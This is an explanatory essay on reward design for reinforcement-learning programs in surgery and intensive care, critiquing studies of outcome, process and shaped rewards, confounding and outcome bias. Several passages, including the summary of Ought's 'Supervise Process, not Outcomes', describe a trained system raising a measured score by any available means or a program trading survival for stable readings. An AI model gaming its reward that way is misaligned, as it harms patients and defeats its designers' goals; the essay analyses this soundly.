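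Removing part of the pancreas is riskier than most operations, so deaths should be a more useful signal there. Gurusamy, Toon and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, combined 21 studies with 6,727 patients and found that, on average, 3.1 percent died in hospital or within 30 days. They then calculated how high a surgeon's mortality rate must be to count as an outlier, allowing only one in 1,000 average surgeons to be flagged by mistake.

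| Operations | Deaths (average 3.1%) | Patients with complications (average 47%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 16.7% | above 64.4% |
| 100 | above 11.2% | above 59.6% |
| 200 | above 8.1% | above 56.0% |

Few surgeons perform even 50 of these operations a year. A surgeon who did would expect one or two deaths at the average rate, and would need at least nine to stand out from the average. For complications, a rate only 1.4 times the average would be enough to stand out. Knowing whether a patient had a complication gives almost one bit of information, compared with 0.20 bits for knowing whether the patient died. But the studies classified complications in different ways, and their rates ranged from 3 to 100 percent. Death is an attractive criterion because it is easy to record, and using complications instead would give up much of that advantage.

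### What pooling hospitals can fix

Unlike a surgeon, a program can learn from patients at every hospital that uses it, which makes the rarity of deaths much less of a problem. Harrison and colleagues' data covered 742 colon surgeons. A program that advised all of them would have had roughly 40,000 operations and 1,200 deaths to learn from in three years, compared with one or two deaths for a typical surgeon.

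The Medicare records that Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues analysed include about 8,200 deaths within 30 days of cancer surgery, 11 times as many as the Florida training set. By Wang's rule, the error in comparable estimates would be about 3.3 times smaller. Pooling is necessary even for judging hospitals, because the median hospital performed 34 of these operations in three years, and less than one death would be expected among them.

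Deaths in such a pool are unevenly distributed, though. More than half followed colorectal surgery, while only about 240 followed the 119,217 breast operations. Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues could not estimate how much hospitals differed for prostate surgery, which had some 60 deaths in 29,207 operations. A program deciding how to handle a hidden gallbladder duct in a patient with a weak heart needs results from similar cases, which even a large pool may not contain.

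Pooling also combines data from hospitals that provide different care. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues found that the odds of death were 44 percent higher at a hospital one standard deviation worse than average than at a hospital one standard deviation better. If the hospitals that prefer a drug also have better nursing, a program could wrongly attribute the benefit of the nursing to the drug.

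Pooling results across hospitals also doesn't make any result arrive sooner, and it exposes more patients to the program before the first results are known. At the rate in the Medicare records, a program deployed in all these hospitals would be used in about 28,000 operations before the first 90-day result came in.

Credit assignment also remains difficult, because each death is a single result of a long series of decisions. Medicare's files are payment claims, which record that an operation took place and whether the patient died, but not what the surgeon saw or how much fluid the anaesthetist gave in a particular 15 minutes. The Florida records contain the doses but far fewer deaths. Getting both that detail and a large number of deaths would require many hospitals to share detailed, timed records. Adiyeke and colleagues say they cannot release theirs publicly because the dates and times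 could compromise patients' privacy, but a program needs the timing to connect a death with earlier decisions.

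## Why survival is a noisy signal

Suppose an 80-year-old man with a weak heart has his inflamed gallbladder removed and dies of pneumonia on day 12. His age and heart disease put him at high risk before anyone made a decision. The decision being evaluated, such as the surgeon's choice to keep dissecting instead of converting to open surgery, may have raised or lowered that risk. The rest of his care also mattered, from the anaesthetic to whether a doctor ordered a chest X-ray when he began to cough. So did chance, because some patients with the same risk and the same care die and others live. A program trained on survival receives a single reward of 0, which combines the effects of all these factors.

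In *The contribution of the anaesthetist to risk‐adjusted mortality after cardiac surgery* (2015), Papachristofi, Sharples and colleagues analysed 110,769 heart operations at ten UK centres, after which 3.1 percent of patients died in hospital within three months. Their model took account of each patient's EuroSCORE, a risk estimate that combines 17 factors. It attributed 4.00 percent of the variation in deaths to the surgeon, 0.25 percent to the anaesthetist and none to the centre. The researchers conclude that mortality depends mainly on the patient. But the remaining 95.75 percent also includes chance and everything else the model left unexplained, so the patient's share must be smaller than that.

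On the scale such models normally use, even a four percent share means that the odds of death are about twice as high with a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average as with a surgeon one standard deviation better. The shares vary between operations. In *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection*, a UK study of emergency surgery for a torn aorta, both the surgeon and the centre contributed to the variation.

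One anaesthetist in the heart surgery study seemed to have worse results than average. He had done 73 percent of his cases with the worst-performing surgeon in his centre, and once the model included the surgeons, his results no longer stood out. A program learning drug doses from those records could have wrongly attributed the surgeon's results to the anaesthetist's doses.

### Failure to rescue

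*Failure to rescue* means the death of a patient after a complication, such as pneumonia or a leaking bowel join. Ghaferi and colleagues (2009) studied how much it contributes to differences between hospitals, using the records of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. According to NEJM Clinician, the patients came from more than 150 hospitals, and the study included only procedures with a mortality above 1 percent. Ghaferi and colleagues ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted mortality, divided them into five groups and compared complications across the groups.

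| | Lowest-mortality fifth | Highest-mortality fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all patients | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Complications were about equally common in both groups, but patients who had a major one were much more likely to die of it in the high-mortality hospitals. Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all patients who had a major complication and died, which is 3.9 percent in the high-mortality hospitals. Matching the best group's complication rate would have lowered that figure only to 3.5 percent, while matching its rate of rescue would have lowered it to 2.3 percent.

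The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A hospital with several unlucky deaths is more likely to be placed in the worst group, and the same deaths raise its failure-to-rescue rate. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality* found that low-performing hospitals had more complications among injured patients as well as more deaths from them.

*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) covers 41,506 patients in Swiss hospitals who had one of five kinds of serious complication around the time of surgery. Of these patients, 17.6 percent died. Among the 61 hospitals with at least 100 such patients, the adjusted odds of death were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. Hospitals accounted for only 3.4 percent of the variation, but the paper estimates that worse-than-average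 performance could explain 1,045 deaths in five years, or 15 percent of the total.

For a surgical program, this means that the same leaking bowel join could earn a 1 at one hospital and a 0 at another.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Chance pushes results in both directions, so its effect shrinks as records accumulate. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2006), in *Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?*, suggest combining deaths from several operations when a hospital has too few from one procedure for a reliable estimate. A *systematic bias* pushes every estimate the same way, so averaging over more patients does not reduce it.

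The most common source of such bias in medicine is *confounding by indication*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it occurs when the reason for a treatment, or the severity of the disease, influences who receives it. For example, doctors often prescribe insulin in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks.

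In the following invented example, surgeons mostly give treatment A to high-risk patients and treatment B to low-risk patients.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who die | 160 of 800 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Low-risk patients who die | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All patients who die | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |

Treatment A is better for both high-risk and low-risk patients, but its overall death rate is more than twice that of B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because 80 percent of the patients who received A were at high risk, compared with 20 percent of those who received B.

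A program that compared only the overall results would estimate survival at 83.8 percent with A and 93.4 percent with B, and would choose B for everyone. Half of these 2,000 patients are at high risk, so overall mortality would then be 13.5 percent, the average of 25 percent for high-risk patients and 2 percent for the rest. Mortality is 11.4 percent under the surgeons' existing habits, and would be 10.5 percent if everyone received A.

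More data would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias. With 1,000 patients per treatment, the standard error of the difference in death rates is about 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 it falls to 0.14 points, but the estimate is still that 9.6 percent more patients die with A than with B. In a comparable group, 3 percent fewer die with A.

Differences in survival after hip fracture surgery may partly reflect how sick patients were beforehand. *Timing Matters in Hip Fracture Surgery* pooled 35 observational studies with 191,873 patients and found that the odds of death were 26 percent lower with early surgery. But frail patients often wait longer while doctors treat their other illnesses. *Thirty-day mortality after hip fractures* cites a study of 4,284 patients in which those with other severe illnesses were more likely both to have late surgery and to die.

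*Accelerated surgery versus standard care in hip fracture (HIP ATTACK)* (2020) then tested speed directly by randomly assigning 2,970 patients to standard care or to accelerated surgery, with the goal of operating within six hours of diagnosis. Accelerated surgery did not significantly reduce mortality. *Accelerated Care of Patients with Hip Fractures is Associated with Lower Risk* combined three randomised trials and found that 10.3 percent of patients died with faster surgery and 10.9 percent without it (risk ratio 0.94, 95 percent interval 0.78 to 1.14).

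Confounding probably explains some, but not necessarily all, of the gap between the observational studies and the trials. The interval still allows for a worthwhile benefit. Most of the observational studies also set the cutoff for early surgery at 24 to 48 hours, while the trials shortened the wait by an average of 12 hours. *Delay to surgery beyond 12 hours is associated with increased hip fracture* (Warren, Bretherton and Parker, 2024) excluded patients whose surgery had been delayed for medical reasons and still found higher mortality after longer waits. However, *Hip fracture surgery within 24 hours* found that timing made no significant difference to one-year mortality at a hospital that aimed to operate on everyone within a day. Long delays may well do harm, but the observational figures probably overstate how much.

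The bias can also run the other way. *Urgent versus scheduled resection in high-grade glioma* notes that sicker patients with these brain tumours are more likely to have urgent surgery. A program that learned from these patients would therefore tend to underrate speed, whereas one that learned from hip fractures would tend to overrate it.

### What risk adjustment can correct

*Risk adjustment* compares the number of deaths observed with the number expected for similar patients. In the invented example, 21 percent of all high-risk patients and 1.8 percent of all low-risk patients die. At those rates, the expected number of deaths is 171.6 for treatment A and 56.4 for treatment B. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 162/171.6 = 0.94 for A and 66/56.4 = 1.17 for B, which correctly ranks A above B.

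A reinforcement learning program makes a similar correction when it estimates Q(s, a), because it compares actions within the same state. If the state includes whether the patient is at high risk, the program will rate A higher in both groups.

Both methods depend on what the hospital has recorded about each patient. Suppose surgeons recognise every high-risk patient, but half of these patients look low-risk in the database. The surgeon has noticed how slowly the patient walks, or has felt that the tissue around the gallbladder is hard and tears easily, but nobody has entered this.

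| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as high risk | 80 of 400 die (20%) | 25 of 100 die (25%) |
| Recorded as low risk | 82 of 600 die (13.7%) | 41 of 900 die (4.6%) |
| Adjusted for recorded risk | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Among patients recorded as low-risk, A looks three times as deadly as B because two-thirds of those who received A were actually at high risk. Adjusting for recorded risk removes less than half of the original 9.6-point gap, so A still looks worse even though it is the better treatment, and an analyst who saw only the files could not detect the error.

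The sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the records capture only in part. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes this as the core problem for programs trained on acute-care records, including the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy of Komorowski and colleagues. According to Zhao, cautious learning algorithms that stay close to what doctors usually do don't solve the problem, because they cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

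The results of risk adjustment also depend on the analyst's choices. Schwappach and colleagues used three statistical models to classify 61 Swiss hospitals as better than, worse than or in line with the national average, and only 32 received the same classification from all three. Hospitals that took in more patients from elsewhere tended to do worse even after adjustment. Those patients may have been sicker than their files showed, but excluding them hardly changed the hospitals' ranking. Schwappach and colleagues say they cannot reliably separate differences in patients, in how hospitals code complications and in the quality of care.

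Differences between patients also complicate studies of whether busy surgeons and hospitals get better results. In *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures*, Wiegers, Sewalt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 studies with about two million patients and judged that most had adjusted too little for these differences. In *The effect of surgeon volume on outcomes after total hip arthroplasty*, Meissner, Ortwig and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of death within three months of a hip replacement were 1.8 times as high with surgeons who did few of them. In one small study they included, those surgeons' patients were on average seven years older. Practice very likely helps, but an unadjusted comparison would overstate its effect if busy surgeons have younger patients.

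Better records would reduce the problem. Video of the operation and sensors on the instruments could capture some of what the surgeon sees and feels, and a program could include that data in the state. The data would still leave out an impression the surgeon formed at the bedside the day before.

### The missing comparison

Even a perfect record of every operation would leave out what would have happened to the same patients without surgery. Let Y₁ be 1 if a patient would survive with an operation and Y₀ be 1 if the same patient would survive without one. The average benefit of operating on patients in state s is

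E[Y₁ − Y₀ | s].

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without surgery, and a file containing only operations has no values of Y₀, the outcome without surgery. If 95 percent of patients survive after an operation, surgery improved survival if 40 percent would have lived without it, but reduced survival if 99 percent would have. A program trained only on such a file might learn how to operate, but it could not learn whether a patient should have surgery.

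Emergency laparotomy shows how hard it is to fill the gap. It is an urgent operation to open the abdomen, often for a blocked or perforated bowel. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (NELA) of England and Wales reported in its *Year 10 Report Launch* (2025) that 8.1 percent of 23,560 patients died within 30 days. *Characterisation of older patients that require, but do not undergo, emergency laparotomy* followed 750 older patients at 64 UK centres who met the criteria for the operation but did not have it (*NoLap* patients), and 79 percent of them died within 90 days.

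The difference between 8 and 79 percent does not measure the benefit of surgery. The two figures cover different periods and, more importantly, the NoLap patients had a median age of 83, 70 percent were frail, and all had other severe illnesses. Surgeons had declined to operate on many of them because they expected the operation to fail, so some would have died even with surgery.

The death rate without surgery also depends heavily on which patients the researchers count. *Enhanced Recovery After Surgery (ERAS®) Society Consensus Guidelines for Emergency Laparotomy* describes a study by McIlveen and colleagues in which 63 of 100 unoperated patients died within 30 days. In *Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies*, the figure was 22 percent, because the researchers included everyone with a condition that might need surgery, and many of these patients could recover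 without it. Among the unoperated patients who were sicker on admission, it was 50 percent. A program could learn very different rules for when to operate depending on which study's records it was trained on.

Hospitals have only recently begun to collect this information nationally. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* announces an audit of 943 patients with a suspected perforation or loss of blood supply to the bowel, at 91 hospitals. HQIP, which commissioned it, reports that 27.7 percent of the patients had no formal risk assessment on file. In McIlveen's study, the usual reasons for not operating were phrases such as "not fit for surgery", which give a program the surgeon's conclusion without the observations behind it.

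### Good decisions with bad results

A patient can die after a sound surgical decision or survive a reckless one. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge the quality of a decision separately from its result. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

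The students gave the same decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*, because the students already knew the risk and could learn nothing more from the result about what the physician should have done.

In a later experiment with 29 people, Baron and Hershey ruled out the possibility that a death might reveal something about the physician, such as poor skill or a warning sign he had overlooked. They told participants that other staff carried out the operation and that the physician knew nothing beyond what was on the page. The bias was smaller but still present. It also appeared when people judged gambles on a fair roulette wheel. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692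 people and again found an effect.

Knowing about the bias offers little protection against it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no. Four believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher. So if surgeons grade recorded decisions to train a program, the organisers should hide the patient's outcome from them, because asking them to disregard it is unlikely to work.

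The students were told that the risk was 8 percent, but a program that learns from results alone has to estimate the risk from deaths and survivals. Baron and Hershey accept that results can properly change beliefs about probabilities over a series of similar decisions, and a learning program relies on this. Its estimate is unreliable when it has seen too few cases, or when the cases are less similar than they look.

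Suppose the program correctly estimates survival at 0.92 for the bypass and 0.90 for an alternative. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each result, counting survival as 1 and death as 0, as in the earlier Q-learning example, one death lowers the bypass estimate to 0.828 and the program ranks the worse option higher. Six survivals in a row would bring the bypass back above 0.90. But if the program always recommends the option with the higher estimate, and surgeons follow its advice, they will not perform the bypass while its estimate is lower.

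Smaller corrections would keep a single death from having so much influence, but would slow learning. They would not help if a surgeon reserves the bypass for the patients who look most likely to die. The program would then learn from thousands of results that the bypass is dangerous, and each new death would seem to confirm it.

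## Rewarding the outcome, the process or both

Designers of a surgical AI may prefer to reward something closer to its decisions than survival, which is known late and depends on much besides the operation. An outcome reward counts only the end result, such as survival to day 90. A *process reward* gives points during care, either for a step, such as confirming the critical view of safety before clipping the gallbladder's duct, or for a state, such as a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) above 65 mm Hg. A *mixed reward* adds the two.

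The designers of a mixed reward also have to decide how much each part counts. Suppose survival earns 100 points and every 15 minutes of stable blood pressure earns 1. A four-hour operation can then earn at most 16 points for blood pressure, far fewer than for survival. If every 15 minutes earns 10 points instead, stable pressure throughout the operation earns 160, and maximizing the reward would mean accepting a lower chance of survival to keep blood pressure stable.

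### The argument for process rewards

Stuhlmüller and Byun make the general case for supervising process in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one. In an outcome-based system, training makes whatever changes raise the final score, whether or not anyone understands them. They give two reasons for preferring process. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, results come too late to learn from. Training on a measured result also rewards the system for raising the measurement by any available means, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

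The main objection to rewarding the process is that people may choose the wrong one. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and its plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Doctors understand the body much less well. Giving beta-blockers around surgery was once an official measure of good care, so a program rewarded for following recommended steps would have given them. POISE later found more deaths among patients given a beta-blocker. A reward based only on process cannot correct such a mistake, because deaths do not change the score.

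Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that training a whole system on its final score can almost always improve that score. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. They therefore expect most systems to fall somewhere between rewarding the process and rewarding the outcome. One example is a business adviser that considers only actions people have approved in advance and chooses among them by predicted results. In surgery, a panel could approve options for cases where scar tissue hides the gallbladder's duct, and the system could choose among them by estimated survival. This would rule out reckless choices, but also any good option that the panel undervalues.

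Ought's argument is about steps that people understand and approve. It gives much less support to rewarding a patient's state, such as normal blood pressure, because a program rewarded that way is still pursuing a measured result, just an earlier one. The program can give drugs that raise blood pressure without treating the bleeding that lowered it.

### The Florida policy for fluids and vasopressors

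The Florida policy is a rare example of a mixed reward in surgery. Adiyeke and colleagues used the records of 50,021 major operations on 42,547 adults between 2014 and 2020. They trained the program on the earlier 70 percent and tested it on the most recent 15,835. The outcome was acute kidney injury, which they defined by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, within three days of surgery.

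Kidney injury followed 11 percent of the training operations, so each result provides about 0.5 bits of information, roughly three times as much as 30-day survival in the same patients. The result is also available within days.

The program received +15 points if the patient had no kidney injury and −15 otherwise. It also lost 1.75 points for every 15-minute interval of low blood pressure (a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg or 20 percent below the patient's usual level). If the kidney result counts once per operation, an injury lowers the score by 30 points compared with no injury. That is about the same as 17 intervals of low pressure, slightly more intervals than an average operation contains. But Adiyeke and colleagues also tried a version that gave the ±15 only at the end of surgery, which suggests that their main version gave it at more than one interval. In that case, the kidney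 result would affect the score many times more than blood pressure would.

The balance between rewarding process and outcome matters because low blood pressure and kidney injury are only loosely connected. Low pressure occurred in 70 percent of the training operations. Kidney injury followed 12 percent of operations with low pressure and 10 percent of those without. Even if low pressure caused the whole difference, preventing it would avoid kidney injury in only about two of every hundred patients who now have low pressure.

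On the test operations, the program recommended the same vasopressor level as the physicians 69 percent of the time, a higher one 10 percent of the time and a lower one 21 percent of the time. The median vasopressor dose was zero, so never giving the drugs would probably have matched the physicians in at least half the intervals, which makes the 69 percent agreement less impressive. For fluids, the program came within 0.05 ml per kilogram of the actual dose in 41 percent of intervals, recommended more in 27 percent and less in 32 percent.

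Adiyeke and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which reweights the old records, to estimate that the program would earn more reward than the physicians, random doses or no drugs. Kidney injury was also least common when the physicians' doses were close to the program's. Neither result shows that following the program protects kidneys. Anaesthetists give unusual doses to patients who are bleeding or unstable, so confounding by indication could explain the link with kidney injury. Adiyeke and colleagues call for prospective validation.

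The reward's treatment of death is a more basic problem. The study excluded patients who died within 24 hours of surgery, so its data lacked the cases in which fluids and vasopressors failed most completely. The reward also has no separate penalty for later deaths. As the paper describes it, a patient who died on day two before their creatinine rose would count as free of kidney injury, and the reward would be +15.

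Adiyeke and colleagues also tested an alternative reward and abandoned it. The model trained on it recommended doses less like the physicians', and higher returns were associated with more kidney injury. The results are in a supplement, and it is unclear from the main text which of two variants they describe. One is the version that counted the kidney result only at the end. The other rewarded stability, with +3 for an interval of normal pressure, −3 for pressure outside the range and −3 for a sudden change of more than 20 percent.

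A stability bonus could produce this pattern because operations differ in length. If the kidney result is counted once, a patient with normal pressure for 16 intervals and no kidney injury earns 48 + 15 = 63 points. A patient with normal pressure for twice as long but a kidney injury afterwards earns 96 − 15 = 81. If long operations injure kidneys more often, higher scores will go with more injuries even though the reward penalises each one.

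### Shaping a reward without changing its goal

A technique called *potential-based reward shaping* gives feedback during care without creating this problem. The designers choose a function Φ, the *potential*, that scores how promising each state looks. When the patient moves from state s to state s′, the program receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ discounts later rewards, as before. The extra reward therefore pays for a change in the patient's condition, not for the condition itself.

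In an example with invented figures, a patient's bowel join has leaked, but drugs are keeping the blood pressure stable. If surgeons operate again, the patient has one unstable day, then four stable ones in intensive care, and a 90 percent chance of survival. If they continue the drugs instead, the patient has ten stable days and a 60 percent chance of survival. Survival earns 10 points. For the shaped reward, γ is 1, and Φ is 1 when the patient is stable and 0 when the patient is unstable or the stay has ended.

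| Expected reward | Operate again | Continue the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 9 | 6 |
| Survival plus 1 point per stable day | 13 | 16 |
| Survival plus shaping | 8 | 5 |

The daily bonus reverses the order of the two choices, so the program would leave the leak untreated. Shaping preserves the order because it adds the same total, −1, to both choices. If the surgeons operate, the program loses a point when the patient becomes unstable, regains it when the patient recovers and loses it again when the stay ends. If they continue the drugs, the program receives nothing for each stable day and loses one point at the end.

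The totals match because the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same whichever treatment the program chooses. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) start from this result in *MEDR*. Shaping gives the program faster feedback, since it learns on the day a patient stabilises that something went well.

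The proof concerns the best policy for the reward as a whole. A program learning from a limited set of records may not find that policy, and confounding can still mislead it. If the outcome reward measures the wrong outcome, shaping preserves that error.

### medR: survival as a test of the reward

Xu and colleagues go further and remove survival from the reward. Their preprint concerns intensive care, not surgery, but it compares outcome, process and mixed rewards on the same patients. The tasks were to choose fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis intensity for 857. The outcome reward was +100 if the patient left intensive care alive and −100 if not. The process rewards followed measures such as a standard organ failure score or, for dialysis, estimated kidney function.

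The medR method uses a language model to choose important measurements and write the reward as code. The reward is based on changes in a health potential, minus a penalty for treatment. Older measurements count for less, so a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago does not count fully.

The table gives the percentage of decisions in surviving patients on which each policy matched the clinicians. It also gives each policy's estimated score, where less negative is better. The medR row is for the version that used GPT-4.

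| Reward | Sepsis: match | Sepsis: score | Ventilator: match | Ventilator: score | Dialysis: match | Dialysis: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own decisions | – | −54.5 | – | −56.9 | – | −87.6 |
| Outcome | 25.4% | −45.3 | 19.8% | −31.1 | 50.8% | −35.0 |
| Process | 27.5% | −13.1 | 21.2% | −25.0 | 54.6% | −39.0 |
| Mixed | 27.5% | −17.7 | 21.3% | −24.3 | 56.5% | −35.6 |
| medR | 27.7% | −12.4 | 24.2% | −19.0 | 66.4% | −34.7 |

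Xu and colleagues argue from these results that mortality should be used to test a reward, not as the reward itself. Since patients can survive poor treatment or die despite good treatment, a program rewarded for survival can learn from coincidences. They propose basing the reward on the patient's condition, then checking whether patients whose treatment earned more reward were more likely to survive.

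A few hundred deaths may be too few to judge thousands of combinations of patient state and dose, but enough to choose among a handful of candidate rewards by how well each correlates with survival. However, a reward that measured only how healthy patients were at the start would correlate strongly with survival and provide no information about which treatments work.

The evidence for medR's superiority is much weaker than it looks in the table. Matching the clinicians is a poor test, since a policy that improved on them would have to differ from them. Restricting the comparison to survivors does not help much because, as Xu and colleagues themselves argue, many patients survive despite poor decisions. The differences are also small. For the ventilator, the gap between the outcome reward's 19.8 percent and the process reward's 21.2 percent is well within the reported spread of two to three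 points.

More seriously, the scores do not measure survival, because Xu and colleagues calculated all of them with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. This favors policies trained on a similar idea of good physiology over the outcome-trained policy, which was not trained on that standard. The process reward tracked mortality poorly, which Xu and colleagues call dangerous. Its policy still scored almost as well as medR in sepsis, with overlapping confidence intervals, so a good score evidently does not require a reward that tracks mortality. In dialysis, the outcome reward and medR were practically tied.

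Some of the comparisons are also uneven. Xu and colleagues report that medR matched clinicians on dialysis 15 points more often than a method in which a language model divides the credit for a patient's survival among the treatment steps. But the two methods used different language models, and the gap shrinks to about three points when both use the same one. Even that figure is doubtful, because the table prints identical dialysis results, to two decimal places, for medR and another method.

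Removing the outcome reward also removes the guarantee that shaping provides, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The intermediate potentials still cancel, so the program's total over T hours is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) − the discounted cost of the treatments.

Since the first state is fixed, the program earns the most reward when the record ends quickly, with healthy-looking measurements and little treatment. In the sample reward for sepsis, the potential loses half its weight every 48 hours. A death affects the reward only through the measurements taken before it. The penalty for treatment discourages needlessly high doses, but it could also lead the program to give too little to patients who need a lot.

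Xu and colleagues designed the decay to stop a policy from keeping patients "in a safe but non-improving state", which they say simpler stability rewards encourage. With γ at 0.99, an hour in which the potential stays at 0.8 earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 even before any decay, so waiting is slightly penalized. Their evidence that the simpler rewards caused such waiting is indirect. Those rewards were associated with survival but scored poorly on a measure of how efficiently treatment improved the patient, and nobody observed a policy keeping a patient from improving. When they removed the potential differences from medR, the association between reward and their combined measure of survival and organ function fell sharply for the ventilator, from 0.69 to 0.41, but only slightly for dialysis, from 0.60 to 0.54.

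### Keeping survival in the reward

A second intensive-care study supports the opposite conclusion. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used data from 47,144 stays to train two policies to choose hourly doses of opioids and sedatives. They penalized one policy only for the patient's reported pain. They penalized the other for pain and also, with ten times the weight, for the patient's death during the stay or within 30 days of discharge.

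Patients whose doses were closer to what either policy recommended reported less pain. But patients died more often when their doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119) and less often when their doses were closer to the joint policy (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and the joint policy recommended fewer.

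Confounding could explain much of this result, which otherwise looks like a clear warning against rewarding a short-term state alone. Doctors may give high doses of opioids to patients who are already dying, to keep them comfortable. The pain-only policy would then resemble the care of patients who died, even if the doses caused no deaths. The joint policy learned which doses accompany survival, so it is unsurprising that similar doses accompanied survival in other patients from the same database. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and list confounding by indication as a limitation.

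Researchers also disagree about how long to follow patients. Xu and colleagues stopped at discharge from intensive care, because a program penalised for a death 60 days later might learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. This concern about credit assignment is reasonable, but stopping at discharge misses late deaths, which are common after major cancer surgery.

Another approach keeps survival as the only goal but updates its estimate hour by hour. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, first estimates the *hazard* h(s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a dies within the next hour. The value of a treatment is then

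Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × the average value of the best next choice,

with a value of 1 for leaving intensive care alive and 0 for death. Suppose one drug has a 0.3 percent risk of death in the next hour and leads to a state with a 96 percent chance of survival, while another has a 0.1 percent risk and leads to a 95 percent chance. Their values are 0.997 × 0.96 = 0.957 and 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.949, so the program prefers the first. No stability bonus is involved, and a doctor can read each value as a probability of survival.

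Nanayakkara compared this method with an ordinary outcome reward of ±1 on 18,472 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died. With the outcome reward, patients in their last 24 hours before death still had a median value above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, as if most were likely to live. The hazard method distinguished them from survivors much better. This makes its advice more believable, but Nanayakkara notes that a program can misjudge how sick everyone is and still rank treatments correctly, and does not claim that the new policy is better than the clinicians'. The hazard estimates also come from past records, so they are affected by the confounding in those records.

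### Linking surgeons' movements to later function

Researchers can choose which steps to reward by finding those linked to better patient outcomes, rather than by asking experts. Prostate removal for cancer is well suited to this approach. The nerves that control erections run alongside the prostate, and the surgeon has to peel them away without injuring them. More than 60 percent of men have long-term erectile dysfunction afterwards, and recovery varies widely between surgeons.

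In *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance*, Ma, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) divided the nerve-sparing step of 80 robot-assisted operations into 34,323 *gestures*, the smallest meaningful contacts between an instrument and tissue. They sorted these into 13 types, such as peeling, cutting without electric current ("cold cut") and cutting with it ("hot cut"). A year later, 34 of the 80 men had recovered erectile function. With a split this even, each patient's result provides 0.98 bits of information, so the 80 results provide as much information as the survival results of more than 550 operations with a 2 percent death rate.

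Surgeons used more peeling (a median of 33.4 percent of gestures versus 29.7 percent) and less hot cutting (1.4 percent versus 1.9 percent) on the men who recovered. Two teams built separate models to predict recovery. Given one man who recovered and one who did not, the first team's model correctly identified the one who recovered 77 percent of the time using the sequence of gestures and 69 percent using clinical details such as age. The second team's figures were 68 and 65 percent. Adding clinical details to the gestures improved neither model.

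The study contains good reasons not to reward a robot for peeling. Among surgeons with a median of 275 earlier robotic operations, recovery was associated with more spreading of tissue and less coagulation. Among those with a median of 3,000, both associations were reversed. The same movement may have a different effect depending on who makes it and where, so a reward attached to the movement alone could teach the wrong habit. The paper is also inconsistent about hot cutting in the less experienced group. Its results link recovery to more hot cutting, while its discussion links recovery to less.

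Ma and colleagues could not adjust for how difficult each operation was. If the nerves separate easily, a surgeon can peel more and the patient is also more likely to recover. Rewarding a program for peeling would then encourage it to pull on tissue it should cut. The gestures are promising candidates for reward, but the study does not show that changing them would change the outcome.

A larger follow-up, *AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures* (2026), recorded the purpose and location of each movement as well as its type. It covered 75,824 gestures in 147 operations by 26 surgeons at five centres. One year after surgery, 35 percent of patients had intact function. The number of earlier operations a surgeon had done did not predict recovery. Labelling movements by context sensibly addresses the earlier study's main gap, since a peel that frees the nerves is a different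 action from a peel elsewhere.

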